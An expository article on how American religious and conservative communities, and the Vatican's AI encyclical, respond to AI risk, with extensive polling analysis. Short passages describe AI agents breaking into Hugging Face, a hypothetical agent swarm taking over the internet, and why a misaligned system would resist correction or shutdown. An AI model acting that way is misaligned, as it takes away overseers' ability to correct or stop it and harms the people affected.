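# How religious and conservative communities respond to AI risk, and which arguments reach them

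## What AI risk means, and which communities are in question

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the early discussion was among computer scientists and philosophers. In the 2020s, churches, other faith communities and conservative political groups took up the subject, and some now ask governments or companies to slow AI development or to test AI systems before release. Most of the evidence about these communities comes from the United States and the Vatican, with a little from Britain.

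### Five kinds of harm

The phrase "AI risk" covers harms that have little in common except the technology. One category is harm to children and relationships, which families allege is already happening. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that several families had sued the chatbot company Character.AI, saying that its product contributed to their teenagers' suicides. This category also includes fake sexual images of real people and chatbots that flatter users until they lose touch with reality.

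Another risk is job loss. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, told Mitchell that AI was already keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs. Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism (the project of using technology to exceed human limits), expected drastic job losses only if AI systems kept improving.

Other people fear surveillance and the power it would give whoever owns the systems, whether a government or a few companies. Complaints on the American right about unaccountable "big tech elites" are mostly of this kind, as is some of the anger in American towns about roadside cameras and data centres.

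Religious people include the threat to faith among AI's harms, which secular lists usually leave out. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Tim Higgins described the sermon in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal column, which Mint republished. Higgins found that some believers object less to AI than to the people building it, because engineers who talk of creating a new kind of consciousness seem to them to claim a power that belongs to God.

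Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Much of the fear concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, but people could also lose control of a much less capable system. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a September 2026 essay that within a year a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could hypothetically take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. *AI takeover*, in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, presented that scenario alongside an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is more than ten per cent.

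A person can fear one of these harms and dismiss another. John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, a British group, told Evangelicals Now that human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist view of the world. Gavin Merrifield, who heads Christians in Science, distrusted AI companies' warnings because the companies had become cautious just as their share prices looked shaky, though he granted that AI "potentially endangers much". Hutchinson preaches about AI's power and its use for surveillance, but he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

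A headline that Christians are worried about AI is little evidence of which policies they support. A pastor who worries about chatbots may want age limits on them, but age limits would not stop a system from escaping its operators, and the same pastor may well oppose the rules that would prevent such an escape.

Loss of control became hard to dismiss as science fiction in the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*, for the Catholic agency OSV News, that in September Amodei called for a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea, and close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace development. Hutchinson told Higgins that in roughly fifty years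 of preaching he had never heard his congregation as anxious about anything as they were about AI, including wars and the economy.

### How religious bodies reach a position

The value of a religious statement on AI depends a good deal on the authority of whoever made it, and churches differ sharply on who can speak for them.

The pope and bishops set Catholic teaching. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which the US bishops' conference publishes, describes bishops as "authentic teachers" whose authority comes from Christ. The pope can define a doctrine without possibility of error, but he rarely does. Catholics owe his ordinary teaching on faith and morals what the Catechism calls "religious assent", which is distinct from the assent of faith. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, normally belongs to this ordinary teaching. Pope Leo XIV issued one on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*,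 in May 2026. A pope can therefore set a position for the whole church, but only surveys can show whether Catholics give the assent they owe.

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and its congregations govern themselves. Once a year they send delegates, called messengers, to a meeting that votes on resolutions. *The FAQS*, a 2021 guide from The Gospel Coalition, describes the procedure. Any member in good standing of a church that may send messengers can submit up to three resolutions a year, with a letter from the church. A committee of ten decides which to recommend, and the messengers vote on those. The messengers can also consider a resolution the committee didn't recommend, but they need a two-thirds majority to adopt it.

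A resolution expresses "opinion or concern", according to the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolutions* page, whereas a motion calls for action. A resolution doesn't bind congregations, move money or direct the work of any Baptist agency, according to the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings*. Strictly speaking, a Southern Baptist resolution on AI records only what a majority of messengers at one meeting thought at the time. Messengers still fight over the wording because outsiders take resolutions for the view of all Southern Baptists, and critics quote them years later. In 1998 the convention passed a resolution on the moral character of public officials, and more than twenty years later critics were still quoting it against Southern Baptists who, they said, had stopped caring about character.

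The National Association of Evangelicals represents forty denominations, which agree to a statement of faith and pay annual dues. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and personal faith; in American politics the word also refers to a mostly conservative voting group. The association presents evangelical concerns to the administration, Congress and the courts. It has no power over what its member churches teach, and its influence in Washington comes from the millions of people who attend them. In 2025 the association listed three efforts in its AI work: defending the right of states to pass AI laws, following bills on sexually explicit AI images and children's safety online, and asking for limits on chatbots. Two of the three concern harms that people already report. The list did not include loss of human control over AI, although the association did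 point readers to its podcast with Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who has long warned about that risk.

A second umbrella body, the National Council of Churches, represents 37 denominations, including the Episcopal Church, with about 30 million members in total. It works by agreement, which can be slow. At its annual gathering in October 2026, the governing board adopted statements on religious freedom, an execution, Cuba and voting rights. Attendees discussed AI at a breakfast roundtable, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), and the council planned a longer meeting for early 2027 to decide how its members might work together on guidance.

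Judaism and Sunni Islam have no central authority. A rabbi or a Muslim legal scholar can issue a ruling on AI, and it carries weight with those who accept that teacher's learning. Associations of rabbis or scholars also publish statements, but nobody can speak for the whole faith. The many independent Protestant congregations in the United States have no central authority either, and the pastor may be the only person in a congregation who speaks about AI.

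### The factions of the American right

The political communities only partly overlap with these churches. Mitchell's January 2026 report sorts the American right into four coalitions then competing for President Trump's attention on AI.

| Coalition | Voices in Mitchell's report | What it wants or fears |
|---|---|---|
| Tech accelerationists (the tech right) | Investor Marc Andreessen; David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI | Wants AI built fast, with few rules |
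| Populists (the populist right) | Steve Bannon, Joe Allen | Fears lost jobs and wants to rebuild manufacturing |
| Pro-family conservatives | Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies | Fears harm to children, family life and human dignity |
| National security conservatives | Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri | Fears that US companies will strengthen China |

Some people don't fit neatly into one camp in the table. Bannon attacked the sale of advanced chips to China as well as the loss of jobs, and Allen wanted states to protect children from chatbots. Religious conservatives are easiest to find in the pro-family camp. Toscano proposed a White House council on AI with seats for religious Americans, arguing that Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to answer moral questions alone. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, traced the whole disagreement to beliefs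 about human nature, saying that people who think a human being is purely material and programmable will have a different idea of a good life from people who believe in body and soul.

Mitchell's account of the four coalitions relies mostly on opponents of the accelerationists. Andreessen's firm did not answer her request for comment. Tim Estes, who runs a company that aims to make the internet safer for children, told her that the other three coalitions make up "80% plus" of Trump's base, but her article cites no poll to support his figure. Her four categories are still a usable guide to who worries about what, and to how odd the alliance is. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, in The New Atlantis, describes a second-term Trump coalition that ran from technology's richest men to social and religious conservatives, and says the two groups soon quarrelled over AI policy.

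### Why outreach became an issue

Few of the people who first worried about loss of control came from these communities. The AI safety field developed on internet forums, in research institutes and inside technology companies. Much of its early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The field had a reputation as secular and left of centre, and in 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, measured the field's political leanings.

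AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. Two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers called themselves conservative, which is six people in roughly 375. This is the basis for the claim in AE Studio's November 2024 post *Making a conservative case for alignment* that over 98% of respondents identified as "everything-other-than-conservative". About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the researchers described themselves as progressive to some extent, and others wrote in their own labels, so the phrase does not mean that 98% were on the left.

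AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and regular readers of those forums were the most likely to take part. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had larger samples, disputed a different result, on which causes effective altruists prioritize. It would be unwise to rely on the exact percentage, but the finding that conservatives were scarce is probably sound, because only an enormous sampling problem could hide a substantial conservative wing. The survey is less useful on religion. Both groups scored low on "traditionalism", which fits their secular reputation, but attachment to tradition is not the same as belief in God.

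This scarcity became a practical problem when Republicans won the White House and Congress in November 2024. People who wanted safeguards now had to persuade politicians and their voters, whose moral vocabulary few in the field shared. AE Studio had spent the preceding months pitching the case to Republican lawmakers and reported that they were receptive. This is the company's own account of private meetings, and its pitch included public money for the kind of research it does. The company's post also conceded that the field needed more genuine conservatives, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

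AE Studio was using what psychologists call moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. A moral frame is a way of presenting an issue that ties it to a particular value. An effective altruist might argue that governments should fund alignment research because uncontrolled AI could harm everyone alive, including billions of people who had no say in building it. AE Studio's argument for Republicans was that an AI outside human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so America should fund the research and lead the world in it. Both arguments support the same research, but AE Studio's appeals to loyalty to the nation instead of concern for all people.

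The policy that advocates request can change along with the value they appeal to. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, but the conservative case the company made six months later "doesn't require slowing progress". A lawmaker who accepts that case has agreed to fund research but not to hold any company back.

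## What surveys show about believers, conservatives and AI

American pollsters now ask about AI often, and most break down the answers by party, but few do so by religion. Surveys of churchgoers are mostly about AI in church life.

### Republicans and Democrats

Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but by a much narrower margin than Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran on 24–28 September 2026. Respondents could answer "too fast", "too slow" or "about right". About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question comes closer than most to asking about loss of control, but hardly anyone would object to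 the aim, and it doesn't ask what people would give up for it.

Three other polls allow a comparison by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the newest poll, in which ABC, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, with some questions put to only half of them. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while ABC News reports independents separately, so the party gaps below are only roughly comparable.

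| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 47% | 63% |
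| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | 24% | 40% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 54% | 80% |

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 46% of Democrats. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern kept rising, and by June 2025 the two were about equal.

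Part of the change is probably due to who holds office. Gottfried and colleagues compared answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The parties were level on AI companies in 2024 but twelve points apart in 2026. The October poll also suggests that who holds office matters, since 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

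It is harder to tell how much of this happened during 2026. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported on an Axios and Harris poll in which the parties' views of AI companies, roughly the same in 2024, had moved far apart, so some of the gap existed before the summer's security incidents. ABC News found voters about evenly split in April on which party they trusted to handle AI. In October they leaned slightly to the Democrats, by 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that overall concern barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, but the total can stay flat while the two parties move in opposite directions.

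Majorities in both parties think the government is doing too little to regulate AI, although the Republican majority in the ABC News poll was small. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of adults held this view in early 2026, including majorities of both parties and of independents. In June the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for AI models. The Star-Telegram reported that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported it.

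Competition with China complicates any Republican support for a slowdown. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Some Republicans presumably want both a slowdown and an American lead. Gallup's 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found a similar mixture in the general public. Americans favoured US progress in AI, and majorities also wanted government regulation and testing by independent experts. Voters who want both may well support testing before release but reject a pause that China doesn't join.

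### Polls on state laws and company liability

Preemption here means a federal measure that bars or overrides state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies, the pro-family think tank where Michael Toscano works, has campaigned against preemption and polled on it several times, so its figures should be read with some caution.

In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules, the Institute for Family Studies and the polling company YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed a federal law that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure, with opposition in both parties. The institute polled again that November, when some Republicans wanted to put federal preemption of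 state AI rules into a military spending bill. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% opposed the idea and 19% supported it.

The June question isn't loaded, but it gives no reason for the ban. Supporters say that companies can't easily follow fifty different sets of rules, and more than 18% of voters would probably have been in favour if the question had included that argument. More than a quarter of voters were unsure, which suggests that many had never heard of the proposal.

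In January 2026 the institute ran a larger survey, of 6,200 voters. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate* (2026) reported that 71% of them had a negative view of how AI will affect society. A month later, Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that only 40% of adults expected a negative effect on society over the next twenty years. Much of the gap must come from the answer options. Pew let people say "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44% did. The institute's two groups add up to 100%, so its results counted nobody as neutral or unsure.

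The same survey is the institute's main evidence about Trump voters in Republican-leaning states. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harms, and would oppose Republicans who push to speed AI up. They also agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one from the investor Marc Andreessen. Their support for regulation is believable, since other pollsters also find Republican majorities for more regulation. The survey is weaker evidence of how they would vote, because people who have just answered a string of questions about AI's harms will say they'd punish a candidate over it, but on election day they choose between candidates who differ on many other things.

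### How the wording changes the answer

Fox News asked registered voters about the pace of AI in two polls. In December 2025, eight in ten chose careful development, to manage potential risks to the country, over rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Early in 2026, six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said it was moving at the right pace and 6% said it was moving too slowly.

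It would be an exaggeration to cite the December result as evidence that 80% of voters want AI slowed down. Voters who were content with the present pace had to choose between care and a race, and care sounds more sensible. When Fox News later offered "the right pace" as an answer, three in ten chose it. The later question was also about AI's use instead of its development and didn't mention China, and opinion may have moved a little in between. Still, 60% is the safer figure for how many voters think AI is going too fast, and it is close to the 63% and 64% that Pew and AP-NORC found in 2026.

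CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so even the 60% figure should not be read as the share who would vote for a pause.

### How much voters care

Voters readily agree that AI matters. In May 2026, nearly eight in ten told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a polling summary for the Rainey Center, Harbath reports that 81% consider it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

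Both questions concern AI alone, and a voter who calls AI urgent can say the same of prices, immigration and health care. Pollsters have to make people choose between issues to learn whether AI would change their vote, and there is little good evidence of that kind. These figures don't justify telling a Republican senator that AI will decide the next election.

Data centres may be the exception. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes them as a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterms, and 58% of Republicans told ABC News they opposed a new one in their own community. But people object to a data centre because of electricity bills, water or noise, and many would be satisfied if the company built it in another county.

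### Churchgoers and pastors

Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptists' publishing house, surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors and 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025. The churchgoers answered online, and all attended services at least once a month (*Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sixty-one per cent of them were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, as were 67% of those with evangelical beliefs. Lifeway surveyed no one outside the churches, so its figures can't show whether churchgoers are more worried about AI than people who don't go to church.

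The pastors' worries were mostly practical ones about using AI for work such as writing sermons. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* lists errors in what AI writes (84%), the difficulty of checking its sources (81%) and bias (76%). A smaller majority (55%) objected on theological grounds that God has always communicated through human beings and that AI is not a person. Evangelical pastors raised that objection more often than mainline Protestant pastors (58% to 51%), while mainline pastors worried more about plagiarism.

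Barna, a firm that studies American Christians, surveyed 1,514 adults and 442 pastors in late 2025 in partnership with the church technology company Gloo. It found that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, but 83% worry that it will misinterpret Scripture. Barna also reported that 66% of practising Christians say AI is improving their lives and 57% call it a threat, as do 72% of pastors. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that 19% of practising Christians rated AI high on both opportunity and risk, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of Americans with no faith.

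The practising Christians Barna surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the general public and nearly as concerned. But in 2024, The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* reported an earlier survey in which Americans who engage closely with the Bible were slightly more concerned than others. The two groups overlap but aren't the same, and more people had used a chatbot by late 2025. Neither result suggests that devout Americans are unusually hostile to AI.

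None of these survey results measure concern about losing control of AI. A Christian who worries that a chatbot will misread Scripture may never have wondered whether people could shut down a more powerful system. Even the word "threat" in Barna's results could mean lost jobs, lazy preaching or human extinction.

### Religion and catastrophic risk

Few surveys break down views of catastrophic AI risk by religious affiliation or attendance. The clearest is an older one from 2023, in which Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of American adults saw AI as a threat to humanity. Business Insider reported that evangelicals were among the most concerned, and that 70% of Trump's 2020 voters saw such a threat, compared with 60% of Biden's.

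By October 2026 Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction from AI, a reversal of the earlier order. The questions differ, though, since something can threaten humanity without a high chance of ending it. Evangelicals vote mostly Republican and may have moved with their party, so the 2023 result is poor evidence of what they think now.

Survey questions about extinction may miss believers' concerns about AI. Torres (2017) cited a 2009 survey by the researcher Bruce Tonn in which Christians overwhelmingly did not believe that humans would become extinct. Someone who trusts God not to let humanity die out may put the risk of extinction from AI near zero and still expect AI to cause a terrible disaster. Pollsters would learn more from religious respondents by asking whether people could lose control of AI, or whether it could kill millions.

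Studies of related questions mostly find that religious people are warier of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a study of Polish university students by Kozak and Fel, which found more fear of AI among the strongly religious than among others. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the views of the public and AI researchers on AI that has experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. This difference suggests that religiosity does not make every group more cautious. Opposition to building a conscious machine may also have more to do with beliefs about human uniqueness than with safety.

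In a Fox News poll of registered voters conducted on 17–20 April 2026, 52% of Catholics viewed AI favourably, while 54% of all voters viewed it unfavourably (Fox News, 2026). Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI the following month, so it could not have affected these results.

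## How Catholic teaching on AI is made and what it asks

The Vatican started with a voluntary pledge that technology companies signed in 2020, and six years later Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical to AI. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report, traces the church's contacts with technology executives to before the pledge, nearly a decade back, when the Minerva Dialogues brought church leaders together with executives from Silicon Valley firms, including Google and LinkedIn.

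### The Rome Call and *Antiqua et Nova*

The pledge is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. According to Rome Call's *The call*, the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry were the first to sign the pledge, on 28 February 2020. The academy is a Vatican institute that applies Catholic teaching on the sanctity of life to new questions in science and law, and its annual assembly that week was about AI.

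The signatories promised to promote "algor-ethics", the ethical use of algorithms. Catholic World Report (2020) lists the principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The text also rules out using AI to exploit people, "especially those who are most vulnerable" (Fortune, 2020).

A company could accept most of this without building anything more slowly. Transparency is the hardest principle to meet because it requires AI systems to be explainable, and nobody can fully explain how today's most capable systems reach their answers. But signatories that fall short face no penalties under the call. The call also isn't church teaching. According to AI and Faith, its sponsors submitted it to the Vatican's Secretary of State for approval, but it is not an official document, even of the academy that led the work.

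Catholic teaching proper came in January 2025 with the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. Filipović, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI. Pope Francis approved the note, so it carries authority, though less than an encyclical.

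Most press coverage was about the note's call for oversight and regulation, but Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, pointed out that much of the text is about what a human being is. The argument starts from the belief that every human being is made in the image of God and so has a worth that no ability or machine can confer. In the note's account, intelligence is a gift from God and includes much more than solving problems. It also involves having a body, loving others and looking for truth. A machine can match a person at a task without having intelligence in this sense. According to 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out*, the practical conclusions are that nobody should treat AI as a person or a god, or let it replace human relationships.

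The note addresses existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, in its discussion of war. After discussing weapons that kill without a human decision, it turns to systems capable of large-scale destruction and reports that some AI researchers fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It says this danger deserves serious attention, but calls the misuse of AI by people with bad intentions the more immediate concern. Catholics who worry about human extinction can therefore cite the note, as can those who think the subject distracts from present harms.

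The note's general method is harder to apply to loss of control. In a passage that CommBox's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) reproduces, the two departments ask people to judge each use of AI in context, by whether it serves human dignity and the common good. They accept that some effects will be unpredictable and want families, companies, governments and others to respond as the effects become clearer. This follows subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them well. The method is sensible for chatbots in schools, which can reverse a bad policy the following year. It would not help with a system that people could no longer switch off, because nobody could respond by the time the effect was clear.

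### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV had linked his papacy to AI from the start. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026) quotes him explaining that he chose his name because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and AI was part of another one. *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights to earn a living wage and form associations. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later.

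In paragraph 90, Leo contrasts two building projects in the Bible. The people of Babel raise a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and end up unable to understand one another. Nehemiah returns to a ruined Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the walls. Leo used Nehemiah again in his speech presenting the encyclical (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), saying that each person had a part to do and that the image of walls was no excuse for shutting others out. He also told listeners not to fear AI. He doesn't object to people building powerful things, but he cares a great deal about who takes part and whom the work serves.

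Paragraph 92 takes the idea of a "technocratic paradigm" from *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The paradigm is the habit of treating the world, and eventually people too, as material to be measured and controlled. An employer with this habit asks only whether software can do a job more cheaply than the person now doing it. Leo answered in his speech that a person is always more than an output figure, a test of mental ability or a set of data.

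In paragraph 98 of the encyclical, Leo also writes that developers have only a limited understanding of their systems, because the systems are "cultivated" more than "built". This fairly describes how companies make large AI models. Engineers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve. No one chooses those numbers individually, and researchers can work out only a small part of what they do. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inside of such models, spoke alongside the pope at the encyclical's launch. According to the USCCB report, he described aspects of advanced systems as "mysterious, even unsettling" and said researchers kept finding behaviour they did not fully understand. The leading systems therefore do not meet the Rome Call's standard of explainability.

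Paragraph 99 denies that AI has a conscience. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, gave part of the reasoning at the launch when he said AI cannot reproduce the human capacity to suffer, grow and love. The encyclical compares what humanity has learned from its failures to scars. A language model can write a good paragraph about remorse because people have written many, but in Leo's view it has never done wrong and regretted it. Responsibility for what an AI system does therefore stays with people, and a company or an army can't hand it over to the machine.

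In paragraph 104, Leo rejects the common view that technology is neutral and everything depends on how we use it. His speech helps to show why with the example of algorithms that deny people health care or jobs because they rely on prejudiced data. A hospital could use such a system exactly as the manual directs, with no ill will, and still treat patients unjustly, because the system was already flawed when the hospital bought it.

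In paragraph 106, Leo argues for a slower pace "at times." He published this nearly four months before the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, so he wasn't following their lead. Because of the words "at times," supporters of a pause can say that a pope accepts the principle that AI development may need to slow down, but not that he has asked for their pause. People who agree with him could still disagree about whether now is one of those times.

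Leo argues in paragraph 107 that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. An AI system could obey its owners perfectly and help them dominate everyone else. This objection applies especially to companies that present their models' good character as a safeguard, because someone in the company has to decide what good character means.

The best-known phrase is in paragraph 110, where Leo asks for AI to be "disarmed". He said in his speech that he chose a strong word deliberately and had nuclear disarmament in mind. Disarming AI means freeing it from ways of thinking that make it a tool of "domination, exclusion and death". It does not mean getting rid of AI, since he also compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. Nuclear disarmament means destroying particular weapons, and inspectors can count warheads. It is much harder to say when AI has been disarmed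 in Leo's sense, and a legislator can't tell from the word alone what to prohibit.

Leo's meaning is clearest when he discusses actual weapons. He said he had heard very troubling reports of increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". On work, he follows *Rerum Novarum* in treating the effect of new machines on workers and their families as a moral question, and he holds that no one may be left at the margins of the change. The encyclical also criticises the mines in poorer countries that supply minerals for data centres. Leocadie Lushombo, a theologian on the launch panel, drew attention to this criticism and said that AI "can very easily be colonial".

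The encyclical's view of human limits also conflicts with transhumanism. Leo XIV (2026) asks people, in paragraph 236 of *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, to accept their limitations as "a natural and positive reality". Transhumanists see ageing, weakness and forgetfulness as faults that engineers should correct. Anna Rowlands, a professor of Catholic social thought at Durham University who also spoke at the launch, said that the document challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity. The same objection would apply to anyone who wants superintelligence because it might end death.

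### Where the pope and AI safety researchers part

The Vatican's own account of the encyclical does mention "loss of human control". The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a study guide that carries the department's web address, lists it as a risk along with automated decisions and concentrated power, "often in private hands". Next to automated decisions, the phrase could easily mean that people let software make choices they ought to make themselves. AI safety researchers usually use it more narrowly, to mean that people try to stop a system and fail.

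Their argument starts from the same premise as paragraph 98, that developers do not fully understand what training has produced. A model that behaves well in tests may have acquired the intended aim, or a different aim that leads to the same behaviour in tests. The difference may appear only when the model has more power or faces a new situation. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a capable enough system with the wrong aim would tend to resist correction. It would need neither malice nor consciousness to do so, which is why a safety researcher can agree with Leo that AI has no conscience and find that alarming.

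Two hypothetical cases show how the two worries differ. In the first, a company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its directors want. The engineers have solved the problem of control, but a few people now rule the rest, as Leo feared. In the second, a democratic government consults widely and builds a superintelligence to benefit rich and poor countries alike, using methods that leave it impossible to correct. This meets most of Leo's concerns about power, but the safety researcher would still expect a disaster.

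The difference affects policy too. Letting many more people build and own advanced AI is one remedy for concentrated power, but it could make loss of control more likely, because each additional developer might make a fatal mistake. Strictly licensing a few trusted companies has the opposite drawback of concentrating power. Leo's comparison with nuclear technology suggests a middle course, since he wants great technical power to come with moral judgement and "public control". Governments that could inspect every large project would have some control over both risks, provided they did not themselves become the few who choose the values.

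In practice, Catholics and AI safety researchers can agree on a good deal. Both distrust decisions that companies make under competitive pressure. Olah conceded at the launch that ambition, competition and money influence developers, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Many safety researchers also fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, so they have their own reasons to accept paragraph 107. A slower pace would give researchers time to understand their systems and the public time to have a say in them. The two groups can campaign for that together without settling which danger is worse. They would be more likely to disagree over when to stop campaigning, because a reliable method of controlling AI would satisfy many of the researchers but leave Leo's question about ownership unanswered.

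### From Rome to American dioceses and parishes

The US bishops took up the encyclical's demands at their autumn meeting in Baltimore in November 2026. They have set up an AI task force led by Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese is in Silicon Valley. Cantú told the other bishops that it would help lobby lawmakers for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The word "development" matters because rules on it could apply to a laboratory before it releases anything, and not only to the schools and employers that use AI.

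The task force's stated priorities are closer to those of *Rerum Novarum* than to those of AI safety researchers. It will follow AI's effects on work and speak up for workers. The bishops are especially concerned about how young people use AI, and they want the task force to collect examples of good practice and teach people how the technology works. The president of the bishops' conference, Archbishop Paul Coakley, called AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence" and said that it is "ours to guide and correct". This view follows from the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God, but as a prediction it assumes that people will always be able to correct AI, which researchers who worry about loss of control dispute.

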